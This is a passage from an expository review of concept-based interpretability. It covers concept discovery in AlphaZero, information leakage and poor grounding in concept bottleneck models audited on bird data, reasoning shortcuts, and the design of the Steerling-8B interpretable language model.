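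Comparisons can help when no single word fits. Ge and colleagues used their system to describe animals and objects it had not been trained on by comparing them to familiar ones. A zebra, for example, has the shape of a horse, the texture of a tiger and the colours of a panda. A program then looked up these familiar classes in ConceptNet to find a name for the new one. For five new classes, it was right between 63 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. These descriptions work like the "similes" that Kumar and colleagues used for faces in 2009.

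### Chess ideas without names

People can see the colours that Ge's networks used, but a chess network may rely on patterns that even experts have not noticed. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

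Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction *v* in the space of a layer's activations. To find one, they start from a position in AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the program, of slightly different strength, chose different moves. From the continuations AlphaZero compared in that position, they look for a direction along which the activations are higher at each step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of a rejected one. If two units have activations of (2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 3) in the rejected line, the direction (1, 0) works, since it gives 2 against 1. Many directions usually fit, so they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which tends to involve few units.

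Most of the directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each direction, they collected positions in which it separates AlphaZero's choice from a worse one. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions, then trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

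The second filter checks for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using its own games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

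The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
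| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were few participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves could have tested that explanation, but the study had none.

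A human list would have missed one of these concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to that same square. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points by the usual count (nine for six), and still have the better position.

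A CBM for chess would probably have scores for material, king safety and control of the centre. Those concepts cover every element of this plan, but not the pattern that connects them. A linear label predictor could not supply that pattern, because it gives each score a fixed weight. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players bring fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. That description would fit many chess plans, and they admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

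### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for such concepts. They assume that networks and people divide up the world differently, so they expect a close look to reveal differences even when a network seems to have a human concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this familiar name encourages people to assume that the unit matches their own concept of sentiment, and that a new word would remind people to check whether it does.

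They add that a good word has a useful level of detail. A full list of weights describes a network exactly but explains nothing, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a move. Words that stay in use tend to fall between these extremes, and people can combine them with other words.

Hewitt and colleagues partly accept the objection that existing words are enough because anyone can describe a new idea in a longer phrase. They agree that existing language may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be too long to use. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. Their argument is therefore mostly about convenience, although the paper's title suggests a stronger claim. Convenience is still important for a CBM, because its users have to read the concepts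 and correct them.

Improvement could bring networks closer to human concepts while they were worse than people, but Hewitt and colleagues expect further progress to move them away again once they are better than people. They therefore disagree with people who expect the gap to close by itself as networks improve.

### Do networks arrive at human concepts anyway?

There is good evidence that networks learn many human concepts without being trained to. For example, Olah and colleagues found that an image classifier had learned the concepts of floppy ears and wheels. AlphaZero is a stronger case because it was trained without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between the network's activations and the concepts of human players. Since AlphaZero didn't get these concepts from people or their games, they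 probably reflect something about chess itself.

A study that starts with human concepts and looks for them in a network can show that the two overlap, but not how much of what the network represents lies outside the overlap. Schut and colleagues tried to estimate this for AlphaZero. In one late layer, its activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for positions from its own games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. They treat these counts as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, which would suggest that the overlap is large and that AlphaZero has some concepts of its own. But a direction need not be a concept, and at the next layer the counts were equal.

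Agreement on a test can also hide differences inside the networks. CLIP was close to people in every row of Burgert's table, but some of the resemblance may come from the vocabulary of the human-written captions it learned from. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images often give the same answers as people when shape and texture conflict. Lu and colleagues tested such a network on scenes whose parts form the outline of a larger object. Internally, it grouped the pictures by the kind of scene rather than by the larger object. The training had changed its answers on one test but had not taught it to represent overall shape in general.

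### What better names could recover

How much a concept list loses depends partly on whether someone could extend it. Some features, such as local shape and the detectors for sharp detail beside blur, are merely unnamed. A developer can recover these by finding them in an unrestricted network, describing them and adding them to the list.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a description can replace a learned concept. The researchers added one invented word at a time to Gemma, a small language model, and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of one kind of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. Across seven concepts, the new word moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the examples. The researchers then asked the model to describe the word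 and used the description in its place, which moved the model 83 per cent of the way. The best single synonym moved it 39 per cent. A few sentences could therefore express most of what the word had come to mean, while one existing word usually could not. However, people had chosen these seven concepts, so all of them could already be described.

Some of the model's synonyms also made little sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 43 sentences to 16 on average, and the same request shortened the replies of Gemini, a larger model. People may therefore not understand a name that works for a language model, which is a risk when language models write concept lists.

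Other features can be named only after people have learned them from examples. The grandmasters had to study examples before they could apply AlphaZero's ideas, and a name would not have helped them much beforehand. Schut and colleagues say that a truly new concept may need a new term. Many existing expert terms also have to be learned from examples. A dermatologist knows what a "blue-whitish veil" looks like, but most other people would need to be shown. A CBM can use such a concept if both the people who label the images and those who read the explanations have learned it. The people who studied AlphaZero's concepts were among the best chess players in the world, and even they missed more than half of the new puzzles.

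Learned representations may also contain information that a short list of named concepts cannot capture. Geirhos and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers described each image only by how strongly every pair of units in a layer was active together, ignoring where in the image this happened. A linear classifier that used these numbers was almost as accurate as the original network. A layer with 512 units produces 131,328 such numbers, counting each unit paired with itself. Each one contributes a little to the decision, and hardly any would mean something to a person, so a list short enough to read would not explain the decision.

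It is hard to prove that a feature belongs in this last group, because someone may yet find a shorter description. AnyBottle nearly matched the networks it imitated, so for those tasks most of the useful information fitted into a fairly short list. But the units carried that information in graded activations and were named afterwards. De Santis and colleagues' models had to relearn each concept from its written description, and they lost more accuracy. Some of that loss may be due to information missing from the descriptions, although the limit on concepts per prediction may also have contributed.

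## Does the network decide by the concepts it displays?

A CBM might give an object the scores red 0.9, round 0.8 and striped 0.1 and answer "tomato". Even though the label predictor receives only these scores, a user can be wrong to conclude that the model answered "tomato" because the object is red, round and plain. The scores may carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with colour, roundness or stripes, which is called leakage. A score may also be poorly grounded, meaning that it responds to the wrong evidence, for example if "striped" rises whenever there is a tablecloth in the picture. Concept accuracy, the share of concepts a model gets right, can be close to 100 per cent in both cases.

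### Size hidden in the score for red

Suppose a CBM has to tell tomatoes from cherries using the concepts red, round and striped. Both fruits are red, round and not striped, so a model that used only the true concept values would have to guess. Size would separate them, but it is not one of the concepts.

Joint training can bring it in anyway. The encoder learns to give large red objects a score of 0.99 for red and small ones 0.75. Both scores are well above 0.5, so both fruits still count as red and concept accuracy stays the same. The concept loss on a cherry rises only from 0.01 to 0.29. In return, the label predictor can compute

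P(tomato) = σ(50·red − 43.5),

which gives 0.998 for a score of 0.99 and 0.002 for a score of 0.75. If the two fruits are equally common, the average concept loss rises by 0.14, while the average task loss falls from 0.69, its value for a guess, to almost zero. This lowers the total loss for any λ below about 5. A larger λ does not rule it out either, because the encoder can use 0.99 and 0.95 instead. That costs only 0.02 on average, and a label predictor with a weight of 300 separates the fruits just as well.

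A user who sees "red: 0.75" will probably take it for slight doubt about the colour. But if she corrects it to 1, the network's prediction changes from cherry to tomato.

### How researchers found the leaks

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training knee models with one concept score instead of ten. For comparison, they predicted arthritis severity from the true value of that one concept, with a root-mean-square error between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the concept. A jointly trained CBM with a single score had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten, so the score carried information about severity beyond the concept it was named after. When the encoder was trained without the severity labels, the errors were much closer to the comparison, between 0.56 and 0.79.

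Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that scores can leak without joint training, which had seemed to be the cause. They removed every four and five from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept applies to any remaining picture, so knowing their true values doesn't help to tell whether a digit is odd or even. A second network still learned to tell odd from even using the finished encoder's two scores, and was right 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

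This happens because a classifier's score for "four" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it would tend to get a higher score, even if both scores are close to 0. The scores therefore preserve some of the layout of the pictures, which the second network can use. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of pictures, and the effect grew as they added more concepts. They warn that a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease do not go together in the data.

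Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two obvious remedies. One is to give the model an unlabelled unit, in the hope that it will hold the missing information and keep it out of the labelled concepts' scores. In an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" when at least two were present, and the model had labels for only two of the three. The true values of those two settle the answer in only half the cases, because when exactly one is present, the answer depends on the third. Yet the two learned scores alone gave almost perfect answers, so they must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled unit did not fix this. The unit did not consistently match the missing concept, and the two scores still carried information about it. The other remedy was concept whitening, which removes correlations between axes. Uncorrelated quantities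 can still depend on each other, and the researchers could still predict each concept from axes assigned to other concepts.

Hard values of 0 and 1 remove any extra information in the decimals. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial tasks whose concepts are useless for the answer by design. A CBM with graded scores was still highly accurate on them, while one with hard values fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. But hard values don't fully solve the problem, because many yes-or-no answers together can still describe a picture in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected.

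Training the label predictor on concept probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced this leakage to two shortcomings: a concept list that lacks something the task needs, and a concept predictor that is too simple. One of their remedies for the simple predictor is to account for dependences between concepts. In the fruit example, the list lacks "large", and adding it would remove the incentive to hide size in the score for red.

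### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues, whose work appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, put numbers on two kinds of leakage. Their concepts-task leakage score concerns what a concept score reveals about the answer, and their interconcept leakage score concerns what it reveals about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two conditions as

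I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) and I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

where Cᵢ is the true value of concept *i*, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the answer. The mutual information I(A; B) measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. In the fruit example every object is red, so the true value reveals 0 bits about the answer. The score separates tomatoes from cherries almost perfectly and reveals nearly 1 bit, all of it leakage. If the encoder also lowered "red" slightly whenever it saw stripes, the score would have interconcept leakage as well.

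Parisini and colleagues report that the two measures predict a model's response to corrections better than earlier measures did. They also found interconcept leakage in CEMs, which already have concepts-task leakage by design because they represent each concept as a whole vector. With graded scores and long vectors, the quantities can only be estimated.

Both measures compare a score with its label, so a model that reproduces the labels exactly has no leakage by this definition, even if it computed every score from the wrong part of the picture.

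### A penalty on extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses two properties of a unit to explain why the usual training permits leakage. A unit is sufficient for a concept if it contains everything needed to predict the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing more. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency, so a unit could in principle encode the entire picture.

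The paper's penalty is a third term in the training loss that makes the unit's value predictable from the concept label alone. It grows with the square of the distance between the value and a target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value. If the units in the fruit example hold logits, the scores of 0.99 and 0.75 correspond to values of 4.6 and 1.1. The penalty pulls both values towards 3, and once they are close together, the noise hides the remaining difference.

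The paper tests this by omitting properties that matter for the answer from the list of concepts and measuring how much information about them a model's units still contain. The table gives the percentage of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that the units remove, beyond what the listed concepts explain. MPI3D is a collection of pictures of simple objects. The bird models used only some of the attributes.

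| Model | MPI3D: omitted information | MPI3D: task accuracy | Birds: omitted information | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| CBM with weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| CBM with medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| CBM with strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

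On MPI3D, the ordinary CBM got about three quarters of its accuracy from information that was not on the concept list. Its overall accuracy of 99.9 per cent did not show this. CBMs even kept some information that was irrelevant to the answer, such as an object's vertical position. All three versions that used the penalty discarded it.

The results for birds are much less clear, because the differences in omitted information are hardly larger than the variation between training runs. On everyday photographs of ten kinds of object, even the strong penalty reduced the omitted information only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent. The paper acknowledges that removing it completely is difficult when pictures vary a lot.

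### What the bird labels can support

The penalty ties a score to its label, so it can only be as good as that label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined what the labels of the bird photographs can support. The study used the usual 112 concepts with two sets of labels, the workers' original per-image labels and the species-level labels from the majority vote.

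Saralajew and colleagues first trained three kinds of classifier to name the species from the per-image labels alone. The best, a small neural network, was right for 37.5 per cent of the birds, while widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70 per cent. They treat 37.5 per cent as the middle of a range in which a model that used only the annotated concepts should fall. Such a model could score higher because the labels contain mistakes and record only "present" or "absent", while an encoder can detect how red a wing is. A model at 70 per cent may have good visual evidence that the labels miss, but its accuracy does not show that it decides by the concepts.

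The two sets of labels agree on about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels the workers were most certain about raises this to just 84 per cent and discards almost half the data, so hesitant workers are not the main problem. The disagreement comes from hidden parts (especially wings and tails), variation within a species, and mistakes. One worker marked body and tail colours for a photograph that shows only the head.

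CBMs trained on species-level labels match them 95 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder that followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with these labels on only about 82 per cent of pairs. They conclude that the higher figure must come from recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. Their argument is a little too strict, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes that a good encoder would not repeat. But the same models match the per-image labels only 81 per cent of the time, which fits the explanation and makes a very high concept accuracy on this dataset a reason for suspicion.

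### Where the species information comes from

Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the displayed scores account for a model's answers. They froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe to name the species from the concept scores, and a second probe to do so from the same scores rounded to yes or no. The table gives each probe's accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and training labels | Model's own answers | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
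|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM, species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The CEM loses 7 to 15 points when the probe has only the scores a user would see. A probe on the CEM's internal vectors recovers most or all of this loss, so the vectors contain the missing information. The CBM's gap is smaller, and Saralajew and colleagues warn that it may arise simply because the CBM's label predictor was trained differently from the probe.

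For models trained on species-level labels, rounding the scores to yes or no makes almost no difference. Nearly every species has its own list of attributes, so the pattern of yes and no already identifies the species. In the score for red, by contrast, the decimals carried the information about size. To find out how the species information gets into the scores, one has to look at the evidence behind each one.

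The encoder may use the whole bird, or even the background, to score a concept that describes only the wing. To limit this, Saralajew and colleagues used encoders in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the picture, like the patch network in the 2018 texture experiments. Each concept had its own set of features, and its score was the best match anywhere in the picture. They trained with only the species-level concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species from the scores.

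| Patch size in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores carry roughly as much information about the species as the workers' labels do. Most of the ordinary encoder's extra accuracy came from information outside a small patch. Some of that information may be legitimate evidence, because a patch can be too small to show the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across several parts, and concept accuracy falls as well. A patch encoder also differs from ResNet-50 in more than its field of view. Saralajew and colleagues therefore do not present the drop from 72 to 43 per cent as an exact measure of what comes from context.

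Joint training brought species information back even with small patches. The probe's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 per cent, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. These changes measure the conflict between task loss and concept loss, since the concept scores became better clues to the species but matched the named concepts less well.

A separate experiment found that a concept's score can reflect something other than the concept's presence. A standard CBM computes the score by multiplying the length of the picture's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle shows how well the picture matches the concept. In one model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and a long feature vector raised the scores of many concepts at once. Holding both lengths constant cut the model's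 species accuracy from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent.

### The head stands in for the wing

Earlier studies had found signs of poor grounding. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Such maps are approximate, and the researchers suspected that existing methods of making them might be unsuited to CBMs. Saralajew and colleagues cite later studies that used other tests. Huang and colleagues found that standard CBMs did not localise most concepts near the right body part with any of the eight encoders they tried. Raman and colleagues masked parts of the birds and found that concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether they hid the relevant part or another one.

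An encoder built from patches allows a more exact test, because each score comes from one patch whose position is known. The bird dataset marks the positions of 15 body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure the distance between the patch and the part named in the concept. They counted a patch within about 34 pixels of the part as a hit, and included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted.

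| Part named in the concept | Hits, species-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often relied on the head to predict wing and tail concepts. Under these labels, anything that identifies the species also predicts "black wings", and the head identifies a bird well and, unlike the wing, is usually in view. Per-image labels reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. On a harder test of whether the patch was closer to the named part than to another part described in the same terms, per-image labels raised the score only from 52 to 57 per cent, where chance is 50. Tails and legs are small and lie at the edge of the bird, which may explain why neither set of labels helped much with them.

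A CEM combines information from the whole picture, so this test does not apply to it. Instead, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far that concept's score fell. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average. Blurring a random area lowered them by about half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. A user watching the concept scores would see almost no change in them while the prediction changed. Part of the reason may be that the user sees probabilities, and a probability close to 1 hardly moves even when its logit changes considerably.

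In the patch model, blurring the named part lowered scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two figures are not comparable because the models differ in encoder, cropping and scale. In the patch model, blurring the head had a far larger effect than blurring any other named part. The model's scores responded to local evidence, but often to evidence from the wrong part of the image.

Saralajew and colleagues limit their conclusions to this dataset and do not claim that high accuracy on it is meaningless. They did not test corrections by users, but their results concern whether a score for the wing comes from the wing, which such corrections depend on.

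### Right answers from wrong concepts

The head can replace the wing because both fit the training labels equally well. The same problem arises in neuro-symbolic systems that learn their concepts only from the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights has learned such a shortcut.

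One commonly used task allows many shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), a network sees pictures of two digits and is trained only on whether their sum is odd. The rule for adding the digits is fixed and correct. If the network labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, it will still answer correctly for every pair. Given a three and a four, for example, it computes 1 + 0 = 1 and answers "odd". It could also label every even digit 1 and every odd digit 0. It would then be wrong about every digit but still answer correctly for every pair, because the two errors cancel.

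The network can replace each digit with any of the five digits of the same parity (odd or even), or replace each with any of the five of the opposite parity. As a result, 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, ways of labeling the ten digits fit every answer, and only one is correct. More examples of the same task would not rule out the others. The error appears when someone uses the labels for another task, such as computing the actual sum of three and four.

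A different task can remove the ambiguity. If the network had to give the sum itself, two threes would have to add up to six, so it would have to recognise a three. Without such a task, the network needs some concept labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes giving it one labelled picture of each digit to establish what each one looks like.

An ordinary CBM learns its label predictor instead of being given a fixed rule, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for purely neural models. The paper still tests the concepts of CBMs, which can go wrong in a similar way. CBMs have concept labels, but these rule out a wrong meaning only if some picture distinguishes it from the right one. When labels are assigned by species, no training photograph distinguishes "has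 black wings" from "belongs to a species that usually has black wings". Labels for individual birds with unusual plumage would separate the two meanings.

### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the assumption that leakage should always be removed. Concept lists are rarely complete, he argues, and a model with an incomplete list needs some other information to be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires a part R of the representation that makes up for what the list lacks:

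I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The right-hand side is the minimum loss from the restriction, so R must contain nearly all the information about the answer that is in the picture X but not in the concepts. The other condition, localisation, requires each named concept's contribution to the answer to stay in the component that a correction changes.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the task loss computed with every concept score replaced by its true value. In the fruit example, this sets red to 1 for both tomatoes and cherries, so the red score can no longer carry information about size. If the model has an unlabelled unit, it can reduce the new term only by storing size there. Storing redness there too would help little, because the true value of red is already available. He hypothesises that training therefore tends to keep redness in the red score and size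 in the unlabelled unit, because that arrangement is simpler.

He tested the idea on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A CBM with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with the new term, identified 73.3 per cent of the species, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained CBM without those units. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well and gave them similar importance. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models. The average was 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different starting points, but only 2.0 for a model with the extra units but without the new term.

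The defence therefore holds only if the concept list is incomplete, the missing information sits where a correction does not overwrite it, and training includes corrected concepts. Without such training, several leaky models in the same experiments hardly responded to corrections. Even these conditions give no guarantee. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that correcting a concept can make answers much worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. The label predictor has learned to combine the model's own scores with the extra information, and a corrected score can produce a combination that it handles badly.

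Whether the bird list is incomplete depends on the labels. Under the species-level labels, the full list determines the species, so Espinosa Zarlenga had to remove 90 concepts to make it incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues call even the full list incomplete, because the per-image labels support only 37.5 per cent accuracy. They agree that some leakage can be benign, but think developers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

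Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leaky models are no harder to interpret, since no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the birds with explaining the model's answer. A CBM without leakage may explain the birds badly, but its scores still account for its answer, even a wrong one. In the model with 500 unlabelled units, the named concepts can have the largest weights while many small weights on the other units together decide the answer. A user who is shown "black wing" and "hooked bill" cannot tell whether the model would have named the same species without those concepts.

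## Can a language model be held to human concepts?

The concept models described so far choose an answer from a short, fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. A language model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from many thousands. Its concepts would have to distinguish "sparrow" from "finch", and also "of" from "for", each time it chooses a token.

Text also has no equivalent of the bird guide that supplied the vocabulary for CUB. No agreed list of concepts covers news, contracts, program code and mathematics. It is hard to decide which words to label, because a paragraph can be about elections without the concept belonging to any one word.

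The first concept bottlenecks for text avoided most of this by classifying whole passages. Text Bottleneck Models had GPT-4 define the concepts and label each text, but this took so many queries that their tests used only about 250 texts per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, introduced CB-LLM, which labels concepts without querying a language model. It handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts and matches the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier.

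CB-LLM also generates text, but for this it needs a side channel, as many image models do. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this channel is an unlabelled pathway beside the concepts, and CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove concept information from it. A second network tries to recover the concepts from the channel, while the channel learns to prevent this. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that CB-LLM still depends on an outside language model to propose its concepts, and that each model serves only one task.

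### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tried to build a general language model on the same principle. Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens of text. In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company presents the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account.

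Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It learned to do this by restoring hidden tokens in real text. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans a phrase rather than a single token.

For each blank, a transformer (the standard network for language) computes a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model's output layer multiplies *h* by a list of weights W_y for each possible token *y*, and the result is that token's logit. In Steerling-8B, a concept module between the transformer and the output layer first splits the hidden state into three parts:

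h = k + u + ε.

The known part, *k*, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. Each has a learned vector and a score between 0 and 1, and *k* is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their scores. The unknown part, *u*, works in the same way, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and the model forms them during training. The residual, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave over. Since the output layer is linear, each token's logit splits the same way:

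h · W_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2). The known concept "baking" has the vector (2, 0) and a score of 0.9, so *k* is (1.8, 0). If *u* is (0.8, 1.5), the residual is (0.4, 0.5). If the weights for the token "flour" are (1, 0.5), its logit is 4, with 1.8 coming from "baking", 1.55 from the unknown concepts and 0.65 from the residual. These contributions are exact, whereas most methods that explain a network after training only estimate them.

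But the three parts add up to *h* only because the residual is defined as the difference between *h* and the other two, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The sum would be just as exact if one invented a meaningless concept called "bird pizza", gave it a random vector and put the rest of *h* in the residual. Unlike a CBM's label predictor, Steerling-8B's output layer receives the whole hidden state, as it would without the concept module. Any restriction must therefore come from how the model was trained.

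### The concept library

Guide Labs built its concept list from text with a system called Atlas, which cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly a paragraph each. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering program then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 groups. Atlas discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 topics. Guide Labs added just over 100 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and AI safety.

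A smaller network then learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Its labels are usable but rough. Another language model rated them on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94. People who rated samples from earlier stages of the process scored them about 0.4 points higher than that model did.

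Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept, and judged that 55 per cent of these word lists formed a recognisable idea and 17 per cent were noise. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of closely related concepts averaged between 2.1 and 2.7. So the names suit the texts they came from. The study did not examine whether the corresponding scores inside Steerling-8B respond to what the names describe.

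Most of the concepts in the library are topics, and 38 per cent of the library belongs to science. A topic such as "Mediterranean cuisine" makes "olive" more likely, but it doesn't help the model choose between "of" and "for". Much of what a language model needs to know, including grammar, probably has to go into the unknown concepts or the residual.

### Four losses and the use of true concepts

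Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight.

| Loss | What it penalises | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Wrong guesses for hidden tokens | The whole model |
| Concept | Known scores that disagree with the labels | The transformer and the known scores |
| Reconstruction | A difference between *u* and what the true known concepts leave over | The unknown concepts only |
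| Independence | Correlation between *k* and *u* | The unknown concepts only |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk. It combines the scores of a concept at the hidden tokens *t* into one probability that the concept occurs at least once:

p = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

If "baking" scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three hidden tokens, *p* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One high score is enough to make *p* high, so the model can learn on its own which tokens a concept belongs to. The loss doesn't measure whether it picks the right ones.

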